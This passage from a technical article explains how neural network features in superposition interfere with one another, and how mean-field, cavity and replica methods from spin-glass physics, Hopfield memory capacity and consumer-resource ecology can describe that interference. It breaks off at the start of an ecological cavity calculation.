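# Mean-field, replica and cavity methods for neural network features in superposition

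## Superposition, interference and the idea of a mean-field theory

In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or showing a dog's snout. A layer of width m has m neurons and turns each input into m numbers, which give a point in m-dimensional space. In the usual picture, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the network adds that direction, scaled by the feature's strength, whenever the feature is present. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so if the number of features n is larger than m, some directions must overlap. Measuring along one of these directions then also picks up a little of the others. This unwanted contribution is called interference, or crosstalk in physics.

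Physicists know sums of this kind from spin glasses (magnetic materials with random interactions between atoms), models of associative memory and ecosystems with many competing species. They developed mean-field theory, the cavity method and the replica method to replace many weak random influences with a few averages. These methods can't be applied to superposition if they require far more neurons than features, but they may work even with heavy packing if they only require large numbers of both.

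### Features that share neurons

The standard account comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who trained small networks on artificial data. In their notation the layer's state is a weighted sum,

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. A feature can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input; only the step from feature values to neuron values is linear. What counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own", and admit that this is slightly circular. In toy models the difficulty disappears, because the experimenter supplies the features. For trained networks, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, judge the evidence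 for superposition to be ample.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were an early hint of superposition, but they do not prove it. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and the features don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions, and also requires that some decoder can recover the feature values to a stated accuracy.

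Superposition is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each one is zero on most inputs. If each of n features is active with probability p, the active count E = np is the average number of active features per input. With m neurons, the load n/m is the number of features per neuron.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which has two features and one neuron. The features x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently. Their directions are +1 and −1, so the neuron's value is h = x₁ − x₂. The readout of feature 1 is ReLU(h) and that of feature 2 is ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

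| x₁ | x₂ | h | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The readouts are wrong only in the last row, where both fail, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the neuron instead represents feature 1 alone and the readout for feature 2 is always zero, the expected squared error is p. Sharing the neuron gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and the difference is large for rare features. At p = 0.005, the error is 0.00005 with sharing and 0.005 without it.

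The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the reading for feature 1 is −1 whenever feature 2 is active alone, which happens far more often than both being active together. The best linear readout of this neuron explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks.

### Interference as a sum

With thousands of features nobody can tabulate the cases, and statistics has to take over. Let every direction have length one, and read feature i by projecting the layer's state onto wᵢ:

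wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ.

The first term is the feature's own value, and the sum is the interference. Only features active on the input contribute to the sum, each in proportion to its overlap wᵢ · wⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

There is a floor under these overlaps, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the mean squared overlap between different directions is at least

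(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

To prove this floor, we put the overlaps in an n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at n²/m, when m eigenvalues equal n/m each. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, n(n − 1), gives the floor. Some arrangements, called tight frames, reach it exactly. Random directions come close, with a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

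The Welch bound restricts an average of the overlaps, and therefore the largest overlap, which cannot be smaller than the average. It does not cap the number of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. The bound also does not limit the error of a nonlinear readout, as the two-feature example shows. Even when directions are well spaced, their sums can be unreadable. Shi and colleagues note that three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same representation as an input with none active.

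Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, turn the bound into an estimate of interference. They use n = 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, with active values uniform between 0 and 2. An active value then has mean 1 and mean square 4/3. The variance of the interference is the product of the active count, the mean square of an active value and the mean squared overlap. At a width of 1,000 the overlap term is about 0.0009, so the variance is

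50 × 4/3 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.06,

and the standard deviation is about 0.25. At a width of 100 the overlap term is about 0.0099, the variance is 0.66 and the standard deviation is about 0.81.

An error of 0.25 may be tolerable for an active feature, whose average value is 1, but the 9,950 inactive features also receive interference. If the interference is Gaussian, about 200 of them exceed 0.5 on a typical input at width 1,000, compared with fewer than 40 of the active features. Raising the threshold to 1 leaves roughly one false positive in every five inputs, but it also discards half of the active features. At width 100, the same threshold lets through about 1,100 false positives per input. A network can apply such a threshold by subtracting a constant, the bias, before the ReLU, but this also shrinks the real signals. Without a threshold, the squared interference of the plain projection at width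 1,000, summed over all features, is 600, while the total squared signal is 67. A network that always output zero would therefore have about one-ninth of the squared error.

The load has little effect on this estimate when the active count is fixed. With 50 features active at width 1,000, doubling the number of features to 20,000 raises the mean squared overlap only from 0.0009 to 0.00095, because the Welch lower bound approaches 1/m as n grows. For large n, the interference depends on E/m, the number of active features per neuron. Adding features therefore increases interference substantially when it also raises the active count, as it does at a fixed firing probability, where doubling the features doubles the active count.

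Here, one number replaces 10,000 different interference sums. Guo and colleagues call this a mean-field approximation, and they also assume that the distribution is Gaussian. Both are reasonable when many features contribute to each sum, none of them dominates, and the signs of the overlaps are unrelated to which features occur together. If two features overlap strongly and are often active on the same inputs, the estimate would be wrong for both, regardless of the average over all pairs.

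### A magnet described by one equation

Johannes van der Waals used a mean-field theory for liquids and gases in 1873, and Pierre Weiss applied the idea to magnets in 1907. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains mean-field theory with the Ising model, a lattice of "spins" that each point up (+1) or down (−1).

Start with a single spin in a magnetic field of strength h, measured relative to the temperature. Statistical mechanics gives its average value as tanh h, a smooth curve that runs from −1 in a strong downward field, through zero, to +1 in a strong upward one. Now place the spin in the lattice, where it has z neighbours. Each neighbour pulls it towards its own orientation with strength K, so the total field on the spin is h plus K times the sum of the neighbours' values. That sum fluctuates constantly, and the exact problem is hard.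 Weiss replaced each neighbour by its average value M. But the spin is itself a typical member of the lattice, so its own average must also be M:

M = tanh(h + KzM).

This is a self-consistency equation. The average value of the spins creates a field, and the field must reproduce the same average.

Switch off the outside field and try Kz = 1.5. Guess M = 0.5, and the right-hand side returns 0.64; put that back in and it returns 0.74, then 0.80, and the values climb to a resting point near 0.86. With Kz = 0.5 the same guess dwindles to zero. The change happens at Kz = 1, and since K is inversely proportional to the temperature, this condition fixes a critical temperature. Above it the spins have no preferred direction. Below it they align without any outside help, either up or down. (M = 0 still solves the equation there, but Kadanoff shows that it has a higher free energy than the aligned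 solutions, so the magnet does not stay in it.)

M is the magnet's order parameter. According to *Influence of Generic Scale Invariance on Classical and Quantum Phase Transitions*, Lev Landau introduced the general concept in 1937 as a measurable quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. Theorists now also use the term for any of the few averages that describe the state of a large system. For superposition, Guo and colleagues use the fraction of features to which a trained network gives an appreciable direction.

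The approximation fails badly in a one-dimensional chain, where each spin has only two neighbours. The equation predicts alignment at low temperature, which Kadanoff calls "entirely wrong" because random flips break the chain and destroy the order at any temperature above absolute zero. Two neighbours are too few for their average to approximate their actual values. Gabrié (2019) explains in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* that the simple theory becomes exact in a magnet where each of N spins acts on every other with strength 1/N, because the fluctuations average out as N grows. The theory's accuracy therefore depends on how many influences act on each component and how weak they are.

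### Disorder that stays fixed

In the simple magnet all the couplings are equal, but in a spin glass they are random, so some pairs of spins have lower energy when aligned and others when opposed. If A and B have lower energy when aligned, as do B and C, but A and C have lower energy when opposed, no arrangement of the three spins minimizes the energy of every pair. Physicists call this frustration, and in a large system it leaves many different states with nearly equally low energy. In the standard model, which David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed in 1975, every spin interacts with every other through a random coupling with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/N. The couplings are quenched disorder, meaning that they are drawn at random once and then stay fixed while the spins fluctuate.

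Describing this system requires a new order parameter, because the average of all the spins can be zero even when each spin has settled firmly into its own direction. Squaring each spin's average and then averaging the squares over all spins detects this order. In a very large system, the free energy per spin is nearly the same for almost every draw of the couplings, a property called self-averaging, but the correlation between two given spins depends on the draw, as Gabrié notes. A theory that averages over the disorder can therefore predict overall behaviour but not the correlation between a particular pair of spins.

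Superposition closely resembles a spin glass, with the overlaps between feature directions acting as the couplings. For random directions, the overlaps have mean zero and variance 1/m, and they stay fixed while the set of active features changes from input to input. The analogy is weaker for trained networks because training adjusts the feature directions to keep the loss low, whereas the couplings of a spin glass are set independently of the spins.

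Weiss's simple argument also fails when the couplings are random. A spin influences its neighbours, and part of that influence comes back to it. In the uniform magnet the returning part is negligible, because each round trip involves two couplings of size 1/N, and summing over N neighbours gives a total of order 1/N. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model the square of a coupling is itself of order 1/N and always positive, so the N contributions add up to a total of order 1. The equations therefore need a correction, called the reaction term, which subtracts this returning influence from the field acting on the spin.

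The cavity method includes this correction from the start. It adds one component to a system of N. Before the new component affects the others, their states are nearly independent of the new couplings, so the total field they produce at its position has a simple, usually Gaussian, distribution. The next step is to compute the new component's state in this field, along with the small shift it causes in the others and the part of that shift that feeds back to it. Since nothing distinguishes the new component from the others, its statistics must match theirs, and this requirement gives self-consistency equations for the order parameters. The full derivation is easiest to follow for competing species in an ecosystem.

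The replica method starts from the partition function Z, a sum over all possible states that gives low-energy states more weight. Theorists can derive the free energy and most other averages from log Z, so they need the average of log Z over the disorder. This is hard to compute, but the average of Zᵏ is often manageable when k is a whole number, because Zᵏ describes k identical copies of the system with the same disorder. Averaging over the disorder links the copies, and the order parameters measure how similar two copies are. Since (Zᵏ − 1)/k approaches log Z as k goes to zero, the last step is to extend the formula from whole-number k to that limit. This extension is not mathematically justified in general. Theorists usually also assume that all copies are interchangeable. This assumption fails in systems with many competing states, for which Giorgio Parisi invented a more elaborate scheme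 called replica symmetry breaking. Theorists have also applied the replica method to memory networks.

The methods have a good record despite such steps. Parisi (2007), in *Mean field theory of spin glasses*, reports that a rigorous proof of the solution to the mean-field spin glass took twenty years of effort. Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, write that mathematicians have had growing success since the early 2000s in making the physicists' ideas rigorous, though some results still lack proofs. The existing proofs cover particular models with particular kinds of randomness, so they do not show that a replica calculation for a trained network is correct.

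### Three limits that share a name

Theorists make such calculations tractable by letting some numbers grow without bound. Bodies of work called "mean field" differ in which numbers grow and how fast they grow relative to one another.

| Limit | What grows | Load n/m | What the averaging runs over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more units than features | m, with n fixed | Falls to zero | Neurons |
| Proportional limit | n and m at the same rate | Stays fixed | Features and neurons |
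| Many features, few active | n fastest, with E and m also large | Rises without bound | Active features |

Much of the theory of wide networks takes the width to infinity while keeping the task fixed. Each neuron then responds to the average output of a huge number of others. The post *generalization and infinite width* distinguishes two such limits by how strongly training penalises large weights. Weak regularisation gives the "standard" limit, and strong regularisation gives the "mean-field" limit. Both have so many neurons that features don't have to overlap, so mean-field theory as used in this literature seems to have nothing to offer on superposition.

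The proportional limit is the traditional setting for spin-glass methods in memory networks, and it allows a load above one. Scale the running example up by ten, to 100,000 features, a width of 10,000 and 500 active features, and the standard deviation of the interference is still about 0.25. Each overlap is weaker, but more features contribute. The larger system is easier to describe, since the same total now comes from more and smaller pieces. (Work on Bayesian networks also uses "proportional" for a width that grows with the number of training examples, which is a different ratio.)

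Guo and colleagues use the limit of many features with few active, where both E and m are much larger than one and much smaller than n. In this limit, the averaging remains accurate at high load but becomes less accurate when the active count is low. With 50 features active on average, the number varies by about 7 from one input to the next, so the interference variance changes by about 14 percent. With two or three active, there is little to average, and in very small layers the result depends on the exact arrangement of directions.

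It remains unclear whether the usual mean-field equations hold unchanged when features are heavily packed. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren use "mean field theory" loosely, for many-body methods that help to interpret what happens inside a network. A reply about superposition in the comments concedes that a small width is "not at all in the usual mean field setting". According to the reply, the effective field needs heavy modification there, but the heuristic picture carries over.

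The size of the reaction term depends on how many features respond to interference. At the Welch floor, one feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to the load minus one, which in the running example is 9 at a width of 1,000 and 99 at a width of 100. In a system where readouts act back on one another, as they can in an iterative decoder, a reaction term of that size would overwhelm the signal if every feature responded to its interference. If the ReLU silences all but the 50 active features, the corresponding sum at width 1,000 is only 0.045.

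## Storing many memories in a Hopfield network

Theorists learned to handle this kind of feedback in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. In their replica calculation, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that all pairs of copies are equally similar. The similarity of two copies is the product of their values at each spin, averaged over all spins, so it is 1 if the copies are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. At low temperatures their solution has negative entropy, which is impossible because the entropy at temperature zero is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy states, and there is always at least one.

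Parisi kept the copies but dropped the assumption that every pair is equally similar. Frustration gives the spin glass many low-energy valleys, and two copies in the same valley are more similar than two copies in different valleys. The valleys form groups, and these form larger groups, so similarity can take many values. As *Spin Glasses* (2025) explains, a broad distribution then replaces the single average similarity. Parisi's solution agrees very well with computer simulations, according to *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2012).

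Michel Talagrand later proved Parisi's formula for the free energy, building on a bound by Francesco Guerra. The shape of the distribution remained an open question for longer. Lopatto (2026) proved in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* that, without an external field, the similarities fill an interval from zero to a maximum at every temperature below the transition, so no finite number of grouping levels is exact.

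### Patterns as resting states

The low-energy states of a spin glass are accidents of its random couplings. In 1982 John Hopfield proposed a network of the same general form whose couplings give low energy to chosen states, so that it can serve as a memory. It has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1. A memory is a pattern ξ, a list of N such values. To store P patterns, the network uses the weights

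Jᵢⱼ = (ξᵢ¹ξⱼ¹ + ξᵢ²ξⱼ² + … + ξᵢᴾξⱼᴾ) / N,

where ξᵢ¹ is the value of neuron i in pattern 1. Neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive weight and neurons that mostly disagree get a negative one. This is a form of the learning rule that Donald Hebb suggested in 1949. Every pattern contributes to every weight, and the load is α = P/N.

Recall starts from a damaged version of a pattern. One neuron at a time adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the weights, and takes the sign of the total, which physicists call its field. Because the weight between two neurons is the same in both directions, no update can raise the energy

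E = −(N/2)(M₁² + M₂² + … ),

which has one term for each pattern (and a constant that does not matter). M₁ is the overlap between the network's state and pattern 1. It equals 1 for a perfect match and is near 0 for an unrelated state, and the fraction of wrong neurons is (1 − M₁)/2. Since there are only finitely many states, the network eventually comes to rest. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stored 18 random patterns in 400 neurons and flipped 28 percent of the values in one of them. The overlap started at 0.44 and rose to 1.

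Some resting states are mixtures of several memories rather than a single memory. If every neuron takes the majority value of three stored random patterns, the state has an overlap of 1/2 with each of them. Its energy is about −3N/8, which is higher than the −N/2 of a single pattern, but Dehghani notes that such a mixture can still be stable.

### The naive estimate

If the network is exactly in pattern 1, the field on neuron i is the correct value, ξᵢ¹, plus about NP small terms from the other patterns, each equal to +1/N or −1/N. For random patterns these terms behave like coin flips, so their sum, the interference, has mean zero and variance NP/N² = P/N = α. The neuron changes to the wrong value if the interference has the opposite sign to ξᵢ¹ and a magnitude greater than 1. If the interference is Gaussian, this happens with probability Φ(−1/√α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution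 function of the standard normal.

At a load of 0.14, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.4 percent. Hopfield made the same estimate, according to Stojnic's *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory* (2024). Recall without errors requires a lower load, with P at about N/(2 ln N). A network of 10,000 neurons can store about 540 patterns by this standard, compared with about 1,400 at a load of 0.14.

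*Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) concludes that a network needs many more neurons (N) than patterns (P) to recall them accurately, because the error grows with √(P/N). A theory of recall does not have to assume this, since it can also describe a network that recalls badly.

The naive estimate covers only the first update. Once some neurons are wrong, the others receive a weaker signal, and more of them may flip. The simplest way to estimate later updates is to treat the interference as fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The overlap then changes from M to erf(M/√(2α)), where erf is the error function, and it settles at a nonzero value whenever the load α is below 2/π, or about 0.637. But in simulations, recall fails at about 0.139, as *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* reports. The neurons have already responded to the patterns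 that cause the interference, so the noise is correlated with their states. The simple formula holds only in networks that lack most of their connections, where these correlations take long enough to build up.

### Averaging over the patterns

If the number of patterns stays fixed while N grows, the unwanted overlaps vanish and recall follows Weiss's equation for the magnet, M = tanh(βM). Here β is the inverse of the temperature, which measures how often neurons take the wrong sign at random. If the load α is fixed instead, there are about αN unwanted overlaps, each about 1/√N in size, so their squares add up to about α and do not vanish. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky solved this case with the replica method in the mid-1980s.

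The replica calculation starts with k copies of the network, all with the same stored patterns. The product of their partition functions, Zᵏ, is a sum over all joint states of the copies. The calculation keeps the pattern to be recalled fixed and averages over the others.

Take one of these other patterns. Its overlap with copy a, multiplied by √N, is a sum of many random signs, which we can call xₐ. For large N, the numbers x₁, …, xₖ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance of xₐ and x_b is the similarity q_ab between the two copies. The pattern contributes a factor of exp[(β/2)(x₁² + … + xₖ²)] to Zᵏ, and the average of this factor is

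det(1 − βQ)^(−1/2),

where Q is the k-by-k table of similarities, with ones on its diagonal. The pattern itself has disappeared from the formula. All the other patterns together contribute this factor raised to the power αN, so the copies, which started out independent, now interact through their similarities.

We then group the joint states by their order parameters, which are the overlap of each copy with the recalled pattern and the similarity of each pair of copies. Once these are fixed, the neurons no longer interact, and the sum over states splits into N identical factors. This leaves an integral of e^(Ng), where g depends on the order parameters, the temperature and the load. As N grows, the stationary point of g determines the integral. The argument requires many neurons and enough patterns that their combined effect is predictable, but it doesn't require N to be much larger than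 P, because P appears only through the ratio α.

To let k go to zero, the theorists assumed replica symmetry: every copy has the same overlap M, and every pair of copies has the same similarity q. They also exchanged the order of two limits, k to zero and N to infinity. The problem then reduces to a single neuron in a field M + z√(αr), where z is a standard Gaussian variable and the neuron's correct value is +1:

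M = ⟨tanh β(M + z√(αr))⟩

q = ⟨tanh² β(M + z√(αr))⟩

C = β(1 − q)

r = q / (1 − C)².

The angle brackets mean an average over z. The equation for M is Weiss's equation with Gaussian noise added to the field, and the equation for q averages the square of the same quantity. The variance of the interference is αr, whereas the naive estimate is α. Other methods give the same equations, and *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* notes that several rederivations rest on assumptions that may be equivalent to replica symmetry.

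### How the network amplifies interference

The factor 1/(1 − C)² comes from feedback. If the network's state has a small accidental overlap with an unwanted pattern, the overlap creates a weak field that pushes every neuron towards that pattern. Some neurons whose total field is close to zero flip to match it, which increases the overlap by a fraction C. This increase strengthens the field, which adds a further fraction C², and so on. The original overlap is therefore multiplied by 1 + C + C² + … = 1/(1 − C). The variance depends on the squares of the overlaps, so it is multiplied by 1/(1 − C)².

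At temperature zero the tanh becomes a sign and q becomes 1, but C stays finite, because some neurons always have a field close to zero. The equations turn into

M = erf(M/√(2αr)), C = √(2/(παr)) exp(−M²/(2αr)), r = 1/(1 − C)².

They simplify further if we write x for M/√(2αr). Eliminating the other variables gives

α = ½ [erf(x)/x − (2/√π) exp(−x²)]².

As x increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a peak of 0.1379 near x = 1.51 and then falls. For every load below the peak, there are two solutions with nonzero overlap. The one with the larger x corresponds to recall, and the other is unstable. The two solutions merge at the peak, and above it the only solution is M = 0.

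The table shows the recall solution at four loads, with the naive error rate for comparison.

| Load α | Wrong neurons, naive estimate | Wrong neurons, with feedback | Variance amplification r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 1.04 |
| 0.13 | 0.28% | 0.64% | 1.21 |
| 0.1379 | 0.35% | 1.6% | 1.49 |

Feedback has little effect at a load of 0.05 but becomes important close to the threshold. More interference leaves more neurons with a field near zero, which makes the network more responsive, and the stronger response increases the interference further. Just below the threshold, 98.4 percent of the neurons are still correct, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.967. Above it, no level of interference is consistent with the response it causes, so recall is lost and the overlap drops abruptly to zero. In Weiss's magnet, by contrast, the order parameter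 shrinks smoothly to zero at the critical temperature.

The jump is sharp only in an infinitely large network. In Dehghani's simulations, the finite size smooths and shifts the jump, and the apparent threshold depends on whether one measures the average overlap or counts the runs that end with an overlap above 0.9. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky estimated a threshold of 0.145 ± 0.009 from simulations, which is compatible with 0.138. Stojnic obtained the same formula for the peak with random duality theory, which does not use copies. The best proved lower bound Stojnic lists is 0.113.

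### When the copies differ

There are two standard ways to test replica symmetry. Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless devised one of them for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model in 1978. It makes the similarities between copies slightly unequal and checks whether the symmetric solution is stable against this change. For the Hopfield network, the solution passes if

α⟨(1 − t²)²⟩ < T²(1 − C)²,

where T is the temperature and t is the average value of a neuron in a given field. Neurons with a definite value have t² near 1 and contribute almost nothing, so the danger comes from undecided neurons. Steffan and Kühn, in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, report that at a temperature of 0.02 the recall solution is stable up to a load of about 0.1376, almost the whole range in which recall works.

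The entropy provides the other test. At temperature zero the theory gives an entropy per neuron of

−(α/2)[C/(1 − C) + ln(1 − C)],

which is negative whenever C is above zero. At the threshold it is −0.0014, so the symmetric solution cannot be exactly right, although the violation is small.

To repair it, Steffan and Kühn followed Parisi's scheme. The first step divides the copies into groups, with one similarity within groups and a lower one between them. The second step divides each group again.

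| Assumption about the copies | Threshold | Entropy per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally similar | 0.137906 | −0.00145 |
| One level of groups | 0.138186 | −0.00010 |
| Two levels of groups | 0.138188 | −0.00010 |

The first step of replica symmetry breaking raises the threshold by 0.2 percent and the second by about 0.001 percent. Replica symmetry breaking changes the solution of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at every temperature below the transition, but it has little effect on the threshold here. This is probably because the recalled pattern gives most neurons a strong field, so few have a field too weak to determine their state.

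Crisanti, Amit and Gutfreund had earlier calculated a different threshold, 0.144, with one level of groups, which seemed to explain the slightly higher threshold in simulations. Steffan and Kühn could not reproduce this value and concluded that it was wrong. An independent check confirmed their own result to nine digits. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* also mentions a numerical solution with infinitely many levels that became unstable near 0.155. That value is hard to reconcile with the tiny second step, and Stojnic's method also gives 0.138186 at its second level.

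### Better weights and sparser patterns

The threshold of 0.138 belongs to Hebb's rule and random, dense patterns. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns the best possible weights could store. For each neuron, the weights have to give the correct sign in every pattern, which is the task of a perceptron, the simplest linear classifier. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, rederive Gardner's formula,

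1/α = ⟨max(0, κ − z)²⟩,

where z is again a standard Gaussian variable. The margin κ is the distance by which the field must clear zero, relative to its typical size. With κ = 0, the average is 1/2 and the capacity is two patterns per neuron, about 14 times as many as with Hebb's rule. If the field must clear zero by one standard deviation, which makes the memories more robust, the capacity drops to 0.52.

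Clark and Sompolinsky also show that a naive calculation, which ignores the correlations between the weights and the patterns, still gives Gardner's formula, but only because of a symmetry in the problem. Along the way, the same calculation gives two conflicting expressions for the capacity. A cavity calculation that adds one weight and then one pattern resolves the conflict. Agreement between a mean-field formula and experiment is therefore weak evidence that the formula's independence assumptions are true.

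Hebb's rule can itself exceed one pattern per neuron if the patterns are sparse. Let each neuron be active in a fraction a of the patterns, with the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and subtract the mean activity before computing the weights. If we scale the weights so that the signal separates active from inactive neurons by 1, the variance of the interference is about αa, because only the active neurons send any. A threshold decides which neurons become active. False activations must be rarer than true ones, so with the threshold close to 1 we need exp(−1/(2αa)) to be below a. This gives a capacity of about

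α = 1/(2a|ln a|),

which grows without limit as a goes to zero. It equals Gardner's bound for the best possible weights in that limit, so for very sparse patterns Hebb's rule loses almost nothing.

Real networks are far from the limit in which the formula holds. At a = 0.1 it gives a load of 2.17, but Steffan and Kühn calculated a threshold of 0.484 with replica symmetry and 0.495 with one level of groups. Earlier simulations by others gave 0.585 ± 0.01. The gap between theory and simulation is much larger here than for dense patterns, and replica symmetry breaking closes only a small part of it. Steffan and Kühn suggested that the simulated networks may get stuck in states that an equilibrium theory does not describe, or that the extrapolation to large networks was inaccurate.

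Mikhail Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigelman found the same dependence on sparseness in 1988. In practice, researchers write the relation as α = c/(a|ln a|) and fit the constant c. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) reports that c is typically between 0.1 and 0.2 and that the relation fitted the simulated capacities of seven learning rules well. If 1 percent of the neurons are active (a = 0.01), the capacity α is between 2.2 and 4.3 patterns per neuron. A network of 10,000 neurons could then store 22,000 to 43,000 patterns with 100 active neurons each, compared with about 1,380 dense patterns.

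However, a sparse pattern at 1 percent activity contains only 0.08 bits per neuron, compared with one bit for a dense pattern. So although the number of patterns grows 16 to 31 times, the information stored per weight rises only from about 0.14 bits to between 0.18 and 0.35. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) adds that the gain depends strongly on the architecture and on what counts as successful recall.

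Other networks replace the squares in the energy with a steeper function. If that function is a power d, the number of patterns can grow as N to the power d − 1, and if it is an exponential, the number can grow exponentially with N. As Dehghani points out, a network that stores each pattern explicitly needs more parameters for every pattern, so these capacities do not describe how many memories fit in a fixed set of weights.

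### From memories to features

Stored patterns resemble feature directions in superposition. The mean squared overlap is 1/N between two random patterns scaled to length one, and 1/m between two random feature directions. In both cases the interference is a sum of many weak random terms, and its size depends on ratios of large numbers.

A layer in superposition differs from a Hopfield network mainly in how many items are present at once. The layer holds a sum of several feature directions, each with its own strength, and the readout should recover all of them. A Hopfield network usually settles into one pattern, and the other patterns act as noise. It is bad at holding combinations. According to *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, equal mixtures of two patterns are always unstable. Mixtures of three can be stable at low temperature, but they combine the patterns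 by majority vote, which erases any difference in strength between them. Making the patterns sparse does not remove this limitation. Kimoto and Okada, in *Mixed states in a sparsely encoded associative memory model storing ultrametric patterns*, report that the capacity for most mixtures of uncorrelated patterns stays finite as the patterns become sparser, while the capacity for single patterns grows without limit.

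Sparseness also means something different in the two systems. A sparse pattern involves few neurons, while a sparse feature is active on few inputs but may have a direction that involves all m neurons in the layer. The arithmetic is still similar. If n features have random directions and each is active with probability p and strength 1, the interference variance is np/m, and the threshold argument for sparse patterns gives a load of about 1/(2p|ln p|). The argument fails for features of varying strength, because a threshold close to 1 would discard the weak ones.

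Feedback also enters differently for features in superposition than in a Hopfield network. A single pass through a ReLU readout does not change the feature values, so C is zero and the naive variance is correct for random directions. This pass corresponds to the first update of a Hopfield network, where the naive estimate also works. An iterative decoder does have feedback, and training has a related effect because it adapts the directions to the interference.

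The replica calculation for the Hopfield network assumes that the stored patterns are independent. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, relaxed this assumption by storing several noisy examples of each pattern instead of the pattern itself. The network can still recover the original pattern up to a critical load that depends on the number and quality of the examples. The predictions agreed closely with simulations of about 1,000 neurons at every level of correlation, whereas an earlier approximation based on the eigenvalues of the weights became less accurate as the correlations increased.

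## Many species sharing few resources

An ecosystem settles into a state in which many species coexist, each at its own abundance. In this respect it resembles a layer with several active features more closely than a Hopfield network does, because a Hopfield network settles into one pattern. Species interfere with one another by eating the same food, and a habitat may have fewer kinds of food than species trying to live in it.

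### Competition for food

Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins introduced the classic model of such competition in the late 1960s. It has S species with abundances Nᵢ and M resources with abundances Rₐ. Species i consumes resource a at a rate cᵢₐ and needs a total intake of θᵢ to keep its numbers steady:

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ (Σₐ cᵢₐRₐ − θᵢ)

dRₐ/dt = Rₐ (Kₐ − Rₐ − Σⱼ cⱼₐNⱼ).

Without consumers, resource a grows back to its supply level Kₐ, as grass does. Consumption lowers the level it grows back to, and the resource disappears if that level falls below zero.

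If the resources adjust much faster than the species, each surviving resource is always at Kₐ − Σⱼ cⱼₐNⱼ. Putting this into the equation for the species gives

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ (fᵢ − Σⱼ AᵢⱼNⱼ), with fᵢ = Σₐ cᵢₐKₐ − θᵢ and Aᵢⱼ = Σₐ cᵢₐcⱼₐ,

where the sums run over the surviving resources. Ecologists call this a Lotka-Volterra equation. The number fᵢ is the growth rate of species i when it has the habitat to itself, and Aᵢⱼ measures how much of their food species i and j share. It has the same form as the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ between two feature directions. Theorists also study a random Lotka-Volterra model, in which they leave out the resources and draw the interactions Aᵢⱼ directly from a probability distribution.

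Only some of the S species in the initial pool survive. In a steady state, each survivor's intake must equal θᵢ. With S* survivors and M* remaining resources, this gives S* equations for M* unknown resource levels, which generally have no solution if S* is larger than M*. Ecologists call this limit the competitive exclusion principle. It doesn't determine exactly how many species survive or how abundant they are.

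### Adding one species and one resource

Advani, Bunin and Mehta answered this in *Environmental engineering is an emergent feature of diverse ecosystems* (2017) with a cavity calculation that adds one species and one resource to a large community. The version here uses the scaling of *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024). The consumption rates are independent random numbers with mean μ/M and variance σ²/M. The supplies have mean K and standard deviation σ_K, and the required intakes have mean θ and standard deviation σ_θ. The calculation uses the proportional limit, with the load S/M fixed.

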